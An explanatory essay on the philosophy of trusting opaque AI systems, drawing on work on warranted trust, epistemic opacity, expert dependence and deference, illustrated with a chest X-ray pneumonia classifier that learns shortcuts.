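# Who has to understand an AI system before it can be trusted: its users, experts, or no one

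## What does it mean to trust an AI because someone understands it?

People rely every day on things they do not understand. A patient swallows a tablet without knowing its chemistry, and a driver crosses a bridge without checking the load calculations. Their reliance is reasonable in large part because they assume that somebody else understands these things. That assumption is harder to make about artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically using example data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The people who build such a network can often show that it performs well without being able to explain how it arrived at a particular output. Philosophers, computer scientists and medical ethicists have therefore asked who, if anyone, has to understand an AI system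 before others can reasonably trust it, and what that person would have to understand.

In medical imaging, *CheXNet* (2017) described a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and produces a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the areas of the image most indicative of the disease. Its developers trained it on 112,120 images with labels for up to 14 diseases, and claimed that it detected pneumonia better than practicing radiologists. *RoentMod* (2025) credits the field as a whole with performance close to that of experienced radiologists, but also presents evidence that leading models may rely on shortcuts, which are image features that correlate with a disease but aren't signs of it.

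Suppose a hospital uses a classifier of this kind. The patient is the affected person, because the diagnosis concerns them. The radiologist is the user, who looks at the image and acts on the output. The hospital is the deployer, and its validation team checks the classifier before and after it goes into service. A regulator decides whether the developer, who built and trained the classifier, may sell it. Each party knows something about the classifier that the others do not.

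### Warranted trust

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean anything from well-founded confidence to habit. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) proposes a narrower definition, in which a person trusts an AI system when she believes it will keep to a particular "contract" and accepts that she will be worse off if it does not. A contract is one specific thing she counts on the system to do. For example, a radiologist may trust a classifier to detect pneumonia but doubt that it does so equally well in men and women, which is a separate contract. Trust also requires risk. If the radiologist has settled on a diagnosis before she looks at the output, she does not depend on the classifier for that patient, so the question of trust does not arise.

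Trust is an attitude, so a person can trust a system that does not deserve it. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, they imagine that ability changing and ask whether the trust would change with it. They give the example of a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good-looking interfaces. But if a doctor trusts a model because of its interface, her trust would stay the same even if someone ruined the model's predictions and left the interface alone. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent and nothing goes wrong.

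Researchers could also run this test as an experiment. They would measure how much people trust a system, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change would indicate how much of the trust was warranted. If a software update made the hospital's classifier miss half of the pneumonias it used to find, a radiologist who compares its outputs with later laboratory results would notice and trust it less, but a colleague who relies on last year's certificate would trust it as much as before. Yet the classifier would presumably not have earned the certificate if it had been that poor last year, so the colleague's trust did once depend on its ability. Whether her trust counts as warranted depends on when the imagined change happens, which the definition doesn't specify. At the least, evidence that reflected a system's ability at one time can stop reflecting it later.

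Some philosophers would not call any of this trust. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, notes the standard distinction between genuine trust, which only something with motives can deserve, and trust as mere reliability, which a well-tested device can deserve. Jacovi and Miller still call it trust because people tend to attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have any.

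### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system reaches its outputs and finding that process sound. They compare it to trusting a doctor who backs up her claims with respectable studies. Extrinsic trust rests on outside evidence, much as a patient might trust a doctor for a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding medical school. For an AI system, this evidence may be its results on test cases, its record in use, or an expert's opinion. Trust based on an expert's opinion is trust by proxy.

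Intrinsic trust requires that a person can follow the process and that the process matches what they already believe good reasoning on that task looks like. A layperson may meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a decision tree is a model that consists of a series of simple questions, with each answer leading to the next question or to a verdict. A tree for pneumonia might have three questions: is there a dense white patch in the lung, do dark branching airways show up inside it, and has the outline of the diaphragm blurred? A patient can follow every branch and know exactly why the tree gave its verdict. But she has no view of how anyone ought to read a chest X-ray, so she cannot tell whether those are the right questions or whether an important one is missing. She therefore gains no intrinsic trust in the tree, however simple it is, although a radiologist might.

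A layperson can sometimes recognize when an AI bases its decision on a bad reason. Jacovi and Miller also count expectations about what a system should *not* do, such as that a program for judging texts should not base its decisions on the number of commas. A patient needs no medical training to see that a hospital's code in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant to the state of her lungs. If someone showed her that the classifier depended on that code, she would have a good reason to distrust it. But she cannot certify that the classifier's other reasons are good, so for positive trust in an expert task she has to rely on extrinsic evidence.

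### Four things a person might understand

"Understanding the AI" is ambiguous, and two people can disagree about whether a radiologist needs it simply because they have different things in mind.

On the most demanding reading, understanding an AI means knowing its mechanism, such as how a classifier got from a particular image to a particular probability. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), a classifier can come to depend on the code that a hospital's software stamps on every image instead of on the lungs. Such a classifier does well on images like those it trained on but fails without warning at a new institution. The paper focuses on this risk in screening for tuberculosis and pneumonia in poorer regions, where a model from a large teaching hospital may go straight to district clinics whose scanners stamp a different code or none at all. Someone who understood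 the mechanism could catch the fault before the model reached the first clinic.

A person can also know a system's limits and typical errors without understanding how it works. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues about pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air trapped in the chest. They found that a classifier scored 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.770 on images without one. On this scale, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every image with the disease ranks above every image without it. The classifier was therefore strongest on patients whose doctors had very likely already made the diagnosis, and much weaker on the patients for whom its help would matter. A radiologist who knows those two scores can give less weight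 to the output when she sees no drain, even if she can't say what a neural network is.

Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. A user can still rely on it for the cases it gets right if she can recognize a pattern in its errors. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its mistakes, rather than on its average score.

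Knowing that the classifier passed its tests is of limited use without knowing what those tests could have detected. A classifier that depends on the hospital code will pass any test whose images all come from the hospitals that supplied its training data. According to Jacovi and Miller's analysis, a test supports trust only if the test cases are correctly labelled and resemble the cases to come, real-world conditions do not drift away from them over time, and a good score implies the ability that the user cares about. A validation team that knows where the test images came from can judge the result much better than one that has only the score.

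Finally, a person may understand the organization behind the system: who built it, what that company stands to gain, how carefully it has worked before, and who will answer for a missed diagnosis. This is often all a patient can judge. Jacovi and Miller argue that trusting a system because one trusts its developer is trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) describes a related dispute about scientific computing. Some philosophers base trust in a simulation on the skill of the people who build and run it. Symons and Alvarado reply that confidence in the builders does not automatically extend to what they build, which needs its own evidence. Their reply seems right for the hospital too. A developer's good reputation is a reason to expect careful testing, but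 the radiologist still needs the test results to trust the system.

### Opacity

A person can usually find out about limits, tests and organizations with enough effort and access. The mechanism is harder to find out about, and the philosophical term for this difficulty is epistemic opacity, which comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know, at that time, all of the elements that matter to its result. He calls these "epistemically relevant elements", and what counts as relevant varies with the process. The definition is relative to a person and a moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions bookbinding as an everyday example. Most readers do not know how it works, but they could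 probably learn in an afternoon at a bindery.

A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements. Humphreys' example is computer simulation. The computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or follow them. Humphreys accepts, though, that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that the computer now solves by brute calculation.

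Philosophers interpret the word "impossible" differently. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes Humphreys to mean impossible in practice, given a person's limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools or a larger budget might reduce the obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Alvarado attributes the obstacle to the kind of being a person is, rather than to her circumstances. If he is right, every other human would face it too, so the radiologist could not get round it by asking an expert.

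The X-ray classifier involves both kinds of opacity. The radiologist could learn some of what she does not know from a textbook, and the developer may be keeping some of it secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that opacity can come from restricted access and can affect only some users of an algorithm. Other gaps remain for everyone. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the procedure for training a network, which is transparent enough that students program it in a first course, from the trained network, where no one can survey all the factors that govern its behavior. But *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the network learns. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social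 Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither the users nor the engineers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can survey the steps to an output in real time, so the problem also extends beyond image classifiers.

None of this shows that trust in an opaque system must be unwarranted. Humphreys defines a system as opaque to anyone who doesn't know *all* of its relevant elements, so nearly every technology is opaque to nearly everyone, including bridges and tablets. He also mentions a much older question about whether users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real. Philosophers had not agreed on an answer when neural networks arrived.

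### Three candidate answers

One answer is that the user must understand the system. In the medical version, which Holm calls the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output only if she receives an explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) give a reason to take opacity this seriously. They consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. He cannot check the prediction, the system might be malfunctioning, and the stakes are high. They argue that if his belief turns out to be true, he was lucky and so did not have knowledge, even if he has evidence that the system is generally reliable. *Critical Engagement* argues more modestly that doctors who can see a system's reasons can weigh them as they would a colleague's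 and so improve their own judgment. This benefit does not show that trust without understanding is unwarranted. On either argument, it is the doctor who needs to understand the system, and the patient still has to depend on the doctor.

Another answer is that an accountable expert or institution must understand the system, and the user may then rely on them. The radiologist already treats her scanner this way, leaving the physics to engineers and the safety checks to hospital staff. For the classifier, the validation team, the regulator and the developer would each understand their part and be accountable for it. This arrangement is familiar and requires little of busy doctors. But if the classifier is essentially opaque, the experts may be unable to follow its mechanism either, and then it is unclear what their understanding consists of.

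The remaining answer is that no one has to understand how the system works. Under what Holm calls the Validation View, a clinician may use a system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings remain unexplained after decades of research, because randomized controlled trials have shown that they help. But someone still has to understand the trials of an AI system well enough to rule out that it scored well by relying on a code in the corner of the image.

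## When may a person rely on what only someone else understands?

Patients whose chest X-rays are read by a classifier rarely understand the trials that tested it. They rely on the radiologist, who relies on the hospital's validation team, which relies partly on what the developer tells it about the training data. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means having to rely on what someone else knows because one cannot check it oneself. Most of their work on it concerns human experts.

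### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not all of them.

Hardwig argues that a layperson who has no evidence for a claim can still rationally believe it if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has evidence for it. He may have such reasons because he knows that she has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even if he could never carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or follow it himself. If it were irrational to rely on experts in this way, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

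The layperson's reasons are odd because they concern the expert, not the claim. Hearing about the expert's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees that experts depend on one another. Hardwig himself says that most of his conclusions need only a weaker premise, that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. It follows that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has the evidence.

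When people rely on one another's word about an AI system, the chain has to end with someone who has evidence, and the evidence needed depends on the claim. If the claim is that a classifier finds nine out of ten pneumonias at a particular hospital, the chain can end with the validation team that measured that rate. To support the claim that the classifier bases its diagnoses on the lungs, someone needs evidence about its mechanism, or results from tests that would have shown if it was relying on something else. If no one has either, a patient's belief in that claim is unsupported, even if many qualified people have told her it is true.

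Hardwig also thinks that a rational layperson should sometimes refuse to think for himself. A patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether it is good. The patient may still refuse to defer if he has reason to think the doctor is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Bias matters less among experts, who can test each other's arguments instead of having to accept them.

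Experts also rely on what other experts understand. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and that about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require.

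Hardwig offers two answers to whether anyone knew the result. Either an individual can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it, and each physicist may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer keeps the traditional idea that knowing something requires understanding it, but denies that the knower is always a person. It would mean that the radiologist does not know that the classifier is reliable, although the hospital might. On either answer, she needs a sound connection to the people who hold the evidence.

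In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that this connection depends on character as well as training. An expert has to be honest, competent and careful, and know the limits of her competence. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* makes a similar point about scientists and mentions Hanne Andersen's discussion of misconduct cases in which senior researchers had trusted the wrong junior colleague. A validation team can fail the radiologist in the same ways. Its statistician may be honest and skilled but wrongly believe she knows enough radiology to choose the test images.

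### What passes from one person to the next

It matters whether a person could check an expert's work. Susann Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague translucent if she has the expertise to do and assess his part of the work herself, and opaque if she doesn't. *Trust in Science*, a chapter in the Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy, adds that a single relationship can combine both kinds of dependence.

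A radiologist who accepts a colleague's reading of an X-ray could check the image herself, so her dependence on him is translucent. Her dependence on the hospital's statistician is mostly opaque, because she could check little of the statistician's work, and the patient's dependence on all of them is fully opaque. Translucent dependence allows spot checks, and an expert who expects them has a reason to be careful. A hospital therefore benefits from employing at least one person who could rerun an AI developer's tests, even if she rarely does.

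"Opaque" here describes a relationship between two people, whereas the epistemic opacity of a neural network concerns a person and a process. Training a person can remove opaque dependence but not essential opacity. In cases of opaque dependence, someone else usually has the training already. Another physicist, for example, could check Bugg's work.

Philosophers disagree about whether an expert can pass on her understanding as she can pass on a fact. If a pharmacist tells a patient that a tablet thins the blood, the patient may then know that it does. Linda Zagzebski, in *On Epistemology* (2009), holds that no one can pass on understanding in this way. At best, a good teacher can recreate the conditions under which a student may come to understand for herself. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining the matter in one's own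 words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Hearing a true sentence does not normally give anyone those abilities. Kenneth Boyd disagrees in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), arguing that testimony can convey understanding in easy cases if the listener already has the right background.

The chest drain that misled the pneumothorax classifier is an example. If an engineer tells a radiologist that the classifier has learned to spot the drain, she immediately sees why it will do worse on patients who have not yet been treated. She can also guess that other signs of treatment might mislead it. That one sentence gives her something close to what Hills means by understanding, though only of the classifier's limits. A patient who does not know what a chest drain is would learn at most a fact. The engineer cannot pass on an understanding of the classifier's mechanism, because he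 does not have one.

Along the chain from developer to user, people can understand an AI system only as far as their background knowledge allows. Past that point, they can be given only a reason to rely on it. *On epistemic dependence* (Shevchenko, 2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable results of uncritically accepting dependence on others for knowledge. For a patient, this gap seems tolerable as long as someone earlier in the chain can act on problems that she cannot, for instance by withdrawing a faulty classifier.

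### How a novice can judge experts on AI

A person's reason to rely on an expert is only as good as their choice of expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks, because confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally requires medical knowledge. The layperson can ask other doctors, but then depends on them instead.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

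A novice often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can watch how he handles a dispute, such as whether he answers objections. His performance is weak evidence about an AI system, since a company can hire fluent speakers. It is more useful when the objection is concrete. If a critic asks which hospitals supplied the test images and the company's expert replies with an average accuracy score, even a patient can notice that he hasn't answered the question.

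Appraisals usually take the form of degrees, licenses and certificates. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) points out that established professions also take credentials away, as when a lawyer loses the right to practice, and so tell the public whom not to trust. She names several organizations that are writing standards for AI, including the engineering association IEEE, but leaves open what form a successful credentialing process will take. It is also unclear which credential would be right. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build a classifier, but judging whether it is fit for a chest clinic also requires knowledge of radiology and statistics.

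Experts' interests are easier for a novice to discover, and in AI they are often obvious. The engineers who know a commercial classifier best tend to work for the company that sells it, and an auditor the company pays has a reason to be lenient. The novice learns less from their approval if they would probably have approved a bad classifier too, though their interests don't show that this one is bad.

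Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert, because she can sometimes check predictions that she couldn't have made herself. Someone who can't calculate the date of a solar eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. An AI auditor's track record is how the systems she approved later performed. But someone has to record their failures and trace them back to her approval, and a missed pneumonia may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. Developers also replace their models often, so an auditor's success with last year's systems is weaker evidence about this year's than an astronomer's last prediction is about the next eclipse.

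Goldman argues that an expert who would accept whatever another expert says adds no evidence by agreeing with him. So a novice can't judge a claim just by counting the experts who agree, though that seems the simplest method.

### When two approvals count as one

Suppose 100 of 200 AI systems are safe, so a system picked at random has a 50% chance of being safe. An auditor approves 90 of the safe systems and 30 of the unsafe ones. Of the 120 systems she approves, 90 are safe, so a system with her approval has a 75% chance of being safe.

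A second auditor of the same quality examines those 120 systems. If her errors are unrelated to the first auditor's, she approves 81 of the 90 safe systems and 9 of the 30 unsafe ones. Of the 90 systems that both auditors approve, 81 are safe, or 90%. If she copies the first auditor, she approves all 120, and the share of approved systems that are safe stays at 75%.

| What the second auditor does | Safe systems with both approvals | Unsafe systems with both approvals | Share that are safe |
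|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every system independently | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 85.5 | 19.5 | 81% |
| Always copies | 90 | 30 | 75% |

An approval is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one (0.9 divided by 0.3), so it triples the odds that the system is safe. One approval raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and a second, independent approval raises them to 9:1. A second approval copied from the first leaves them at 3:1.

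Two auditors can lack independence even if they never speak to each other. If both test a classifier for chest images on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data, both will pass a model that relies on the hospital code in the corner of each image, and the second approval adds no evidence that the model is free of that fault. A novice who hears that several experts have approved a system should therefore ask whether they used different test data, which matters more than whether they work for different firms.

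Rejections matter too. If the first auditor approves a system and an independent second auditor rejects it, the chance that it is safe falls from 75% to 30%, because these auditors reject an unsafe system seven times as often as a safe one. A developer therefore has a reason to hide rejections. Suppose it consults two independent auditors and shows the hospital a single approval whenever it gets at least one. It would get one for 99 of the 100 safe systems, but also for 51 of the 100 unsafe ones. A system presented with one approval would then have a 66% chance of being safe instead of 75%. How much real auditors may see and publish depends on laws and contracts, but a hospital can at least ask whether anyone else has examined the system.

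### Treating the AI as the expert

A validation team that vouches for a classifier is an expert *about* an AI, and a radiologist who relies on the team has trust by proxy. Some philosophers ask instead whether the AI can serve as the expert. That involves a different claim, because the team vouches that the classifier is reliable, whereas the classifier's output is that this patient has pneumonia. A person can defer to the team about the classifier's reliability and still decide that a doctor should make the diagnosis.

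Ross defends a version of the second idea. An expert's reasoning is already opaque to most people, she argues, and patients trust doctors because institutions verify them. She thinks people want transparency from AI mainly as a sign that it is trustworthy. If other signs can show this, an opaque AI might be acceptable even when the stakes are high.

She adapts Hardwig's description of the layperson into three conditions for using an opaque model in such cases:

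1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended for the opaque model.
2. Transparent models are not practically capable of doing it.
3. No one can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

Ross also requires the benefits of success to outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of not doing the task. People would have to stay involved to weigh competing values and watch for biased results. She expects many opaque systems already in use to fail these conditions. A chest X-ray classifier might meet the first one in a region with far more X-rays than radiologists can read, but probably not in a well-staffed teaching hospital.

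The conditions establish when opacity is excusable but not whether the model is any good, and Ross accepts that judging the model needs a framework of its own. She suggests building several models with different designs and training data and checking whether they reach the same decision. The arithmetic of the two auditors applies here too, because models trained on the same archive of X-rays may well share its faults. She doubts that enough independent models exist at present.

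The public can also judge a human profession by its long history. Ross tentatively proposes measuring an AI's history in epochs, or complete passes through the training data, but calls any such substitute highly speculative. Epochs seem a poor replacement for years of practice, since a model can go through the same images a thousand times without anyone learning how it would perform at another clinic.

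Other doctors can follow a doctor's reasoning even when her patients can't. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that human experts work within a shared framework that lets others partly reconstruct their reasons. This allows peers to identify a biased or careless colleague. An opaque classifier has no peers who can check its reasoning, so people have to test it instead.

### How much weight an AI's output should get

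Lange thinks that at least some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, meaning sources much better placed than the user to get a certain kind of question right. The most deferential response to such a system is what he calls AI preemptionism, a view he adapts from Zagzebski's work on human authorities. It holds that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons rather than add to them. The argument for it is that if the AI is right more often than the user, she will usually do worse by mixing in her own opinion.

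In a made-up example, a classifier gives the right verdict for 90 of 100 patients and a radiologist for 80, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree about 26 patients, and the classifier is right about 18 of them. If the radiologist settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the number of correct verdicts would fall from 90 to about 85. But perhaps ten of the disagreements concern patients without a chest drain, and she is right about seven of those. If she overrules the classifier for these ten patients and defers to it otherwise, 94 verdicts are correct. Full deference is therefore the best policy only for someone who can't tell where the AI is likely to be wrong.

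Lange raises three objections to preemptionism. The user may have reasons that the AI did not take into account, and she may assume from its good record that it did. Deference can also trap people in a bad information environment, because an AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might put them on guard. This seems truer of an image classifier than of a chatbot, which can express doubt, though perhaps unreliably. Finally, a doctor who sets aside her medical reasoning for an unexplained output gives up one basis for her belief without getting another.

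His alternative, the total evidence view, treats the output as one weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

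In ordinary cases, where none of these applies, this rule and preemptionism require the same thing of the user. The two views differ mainly in the exceptions, which users need knowledge to recognize. A radiologist with a good validation report can tell whether a child falls outside the range of patients on whom the hospital tested its X-ray classifier. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough may have no such report and cannot easily tell what the chatbot took into account. Lange concludes that few current systems meet his requirements easily, although narrow medical imaging tools can come close after rigorous clinical validation.

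### Whether people's trust follows these norms

To defer well, a person must know what she does not understand. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) tested whether people know this in four experiments about unfamiliar natural phenomena. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not yet understand it. Although no one received an explanation, participants rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists understood the phenomenon.

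In one of the experiments, the effect disappeared when the scientists supposedly kept their explanation secret. This is partly sensible, because other people's understanding is of little use to someone who can't access it. But having access to an explanation doesn't mean one understands it. Rabb, Han and Sloman later found a similar effect in five experiments on public policies (*How Others Drive Our Sense of Understanding of Policies*, 2021). Two of the three researchers had run the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

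None of these experiments was about AI. If the effect carries over, a patient who hears that engineers fully understand a classifier may feel that she understands it herself. She would then mistake trust by proxy for intrinsic trust, and might see less reason to ask who the engineers are or what they tested.

Two experiments from 2026 studied people who depend on an expert with an AI assistant. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people go through a simulated course-planning session with an academic advisor. The advisor worked alone, called on an AI to check the plan, or had an AI monitoring the session automatically. In half of the conditions, the advisor at first overlooked an invalid course. Every session ended with a correct schedule, but participants could not check it themselves.

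Participants rated the advisor as less trustworthy when he made a mistake, even though the final schedule was right. On a scale from 1 to 100, he averaged about 85 without a mistake and 64 with one when he worked alone, and 83 and 67 when he called on the AI. Trust in the AI did not rise significantly when it caught the mistake, and how it entered the session made no significant difference to any rating. Kim and colleagues caution that the study could have missed smaller effects, and that the AI was always right, which gave participants little to judge it by.

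Lower trust in the advisor fits the norms, since overlooking an invalid course is evidence about his ability. It's harder to say whether participants should have trusted the AI more. Catching a mistake is some evidence that a checker works, but participants saw only one session and had to rely on the AI's claim that the course was invalid.

In the second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient during an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. They watched a video in which the technician checked his work against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or had an AI monitoring him throughout. Again, every scan ended successfully. The researchers pooled the results with those from the advising study and found that expert mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert that the two studies shared, while ratings of the AI did not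 change significantly.

Unlike the advising study, the medical study also found that participants rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored him automatically (5.7 on a seven-point scale) than when he asked the AI (5.0) or used the book (4.6). The difference between asking the AI and using the book was not statistically significant. Some participants saw the technician's request for help as a sign of inexperience and others saw it as conscientious, but Kim and colleagues treat these comments as anecdotal.

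The participants were online volunteers watching a simulation, and real patients may react differently. However the technician checked his work, he made the same two mistakes, or none, so his skill cannot explain the full-point difference. By Jacovi and Miller's test, that part of the participants' confidence in him was unwarranted because it reflected the hospital's software, unless they took constant monitoring as a sign of a careful hospital that hires good technicians.

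## Must the user understand the system?

Every extra person in a chain of trust may be wrong or careless. A user who understood the system herself would depend on fewer people. Holm defends a requirement for this kind of understanding in medicine, called the Explanation View.

As with the pneumothorax classifier, a radiologist can know when a system is likely to fail, meaning on which kinds of patient and image, without understanding its mechanism. Conversely, an engineer could follow every calculation in a small model and still not know that it does badly on children, because that depends on how children's lungs differ from those in the training images. People who argue that the user must understand the system usually mean its mechanism, but several of their arguments support only the need to know when it fails.

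### Only the user sees the patient

A validation team, which does most of its work before patients arrive, can report that a classifier finds nine out of ten pneumonias, but not which cases it will miss. When it misses one at night, the doctor looking at the screen may be the only person who can catch the error. *Data over dialogue* (2025) objects to opaque systems partly because they make it harder for clinicians to test an output against their own knowledge and experience. It also argues that a system's effect on patients depends on how users respond to it as well as on its accuracy. A less accurate system that doctors can interpret may therefore sometimes lead to better results than a more accurate opaque one.

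Suppose an opaque classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the radiologist, who can't tell where it goes wrong, accepts every output. An interpretable classifier is right about only 85. If she can follow its reasons well enough to correct 8 of its 15 errors, and wrongly overrules it for 2 other patients, 91 patients get the right diagnosis. If she corrects only 5 errors, the total is 88, and the opaque classifier is the better choice. Whether an interpretable system is better therefore depends on how many errors doctors catch when they can see its reasons, which experiments would have to measure.

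Defenders of opaque systems reply that doctors already depend on colleagues whose reasoning they can't inspect. An experienced radiologist may recognize a lesion at a glance without being able to say how. Bearman and Ajjawi conclude from this that learners should practice working with opacity instead of trying to see inside the black box. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts the point about colleagues but rejects the conclusion. It argues that in clinical diagnosis an opaque colleague differs from an opaque model, partly because a doctor can question the colleague and hold him to account. A radiologist who can't explain how he recognized a lesion can still look again or admit that the image was poor.

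Another reply compares AI systems to drugs. The philosopher Alex John London argues that rigorous testing is often a better guide than theories about why a treatment works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, presents both this view and a rebuttal. Researchers often claim that the results of drug trials carry over to ordinary practice, but a change in the data can badly damage a model's performance, even at another hospital in the same city. If that is right, a doctor using a classifier has to check whether her patient and scanner resemble the ones in the trial, a kind of check she rarely has to make before prescribing a tablet. To do this, she has to know when the classifier fails, but not how it works.

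A doctor who uses a classifier on one image at a time is unlikely to notice that it depends on the hospital code in the corner, because each output may look plausible on its own. Someone who compares error rates across several hospitals is much more likely to notice. The doctor is better placed to catch problems visible in a single case, such as a badly positioned patient or an old surgical scar.

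### Does the doctor know that the patient has pneumonia?

Schmidt and colleagues claim that a doctor gains no knowledge from a reliable but opaque system. Their claim draws on the distinction between knowing something and having a true belief for a good reason, which philosophers often illustrate with a stopped clock. A woman looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and she has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time, because the clock was right only by luck.

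According to one popular account, she lacks a safe belief, meaning one that could not easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, explains safety in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have gone. A belief is safe if, in worlds relevantly similar to the actual one, it is true whenever the person still holds it. The woman's belief is not safe because if she had looked at the clock five minutes later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

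Schmidt and colleagues apply a version of this condition to a prediction that breast cancer will return. On the X-ray example, their argument would go as follows:

1. The classifier gives a high probability of pneumonia. The doctor comes to believe that the patient has pneumonia, and she does.
2. He has good evidence that the classifier is reliable, such as the hospital's validation report.
3. AI systems sometimes malfunction. After a faulty software update, for example, the classifier might give the same high probability for healthy lungs.
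4. The doctor can't check whether the output is correct, and because the system is opaque, he can't tell a malfunction from normal operation.
5. From his perspective, then, he could easily have held the same belief and been wrong.
6. Knowledge requires that he could not easily have been wrong. He therefore doesn't know that the patient has pneumonia, even though she does and he has good evidence for it.

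The fifth step separates their condition, which they call Safety*, from the usual one. If engineers maintain the classifier so well that a malfunction is in fact a remote possibility, the doctor's belief may be safe on the usual condition even if he has never heard of them. Safety* depends on the doctor's own perspective, so the engineers' work presumably helps him only if he has some way of knowing about it. The high stakes also matter, because a person can reasonably ignore a small chance of error about tomorrow's weather, but such a chance is harder to ignore when a patient may go without treatment.

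One objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. Doctors can't check a blood analyzer's results just by looking at them, and analyzers malfunction. If the argument implied that doctors never know a patient's potassium level, most people would conclude that one of its premises was false. A defender could answer that laboratories regularly run samples with known values through their analyzers, so the staff would notice a fault. But this check doesn't require doctors to understand the machine. A hospital could do the same with its classifier by feeding it X-rays with confirmed diagnoses every morning. That would catch many faulty updates, though it wouldn't show whether a particular patient is unusual.

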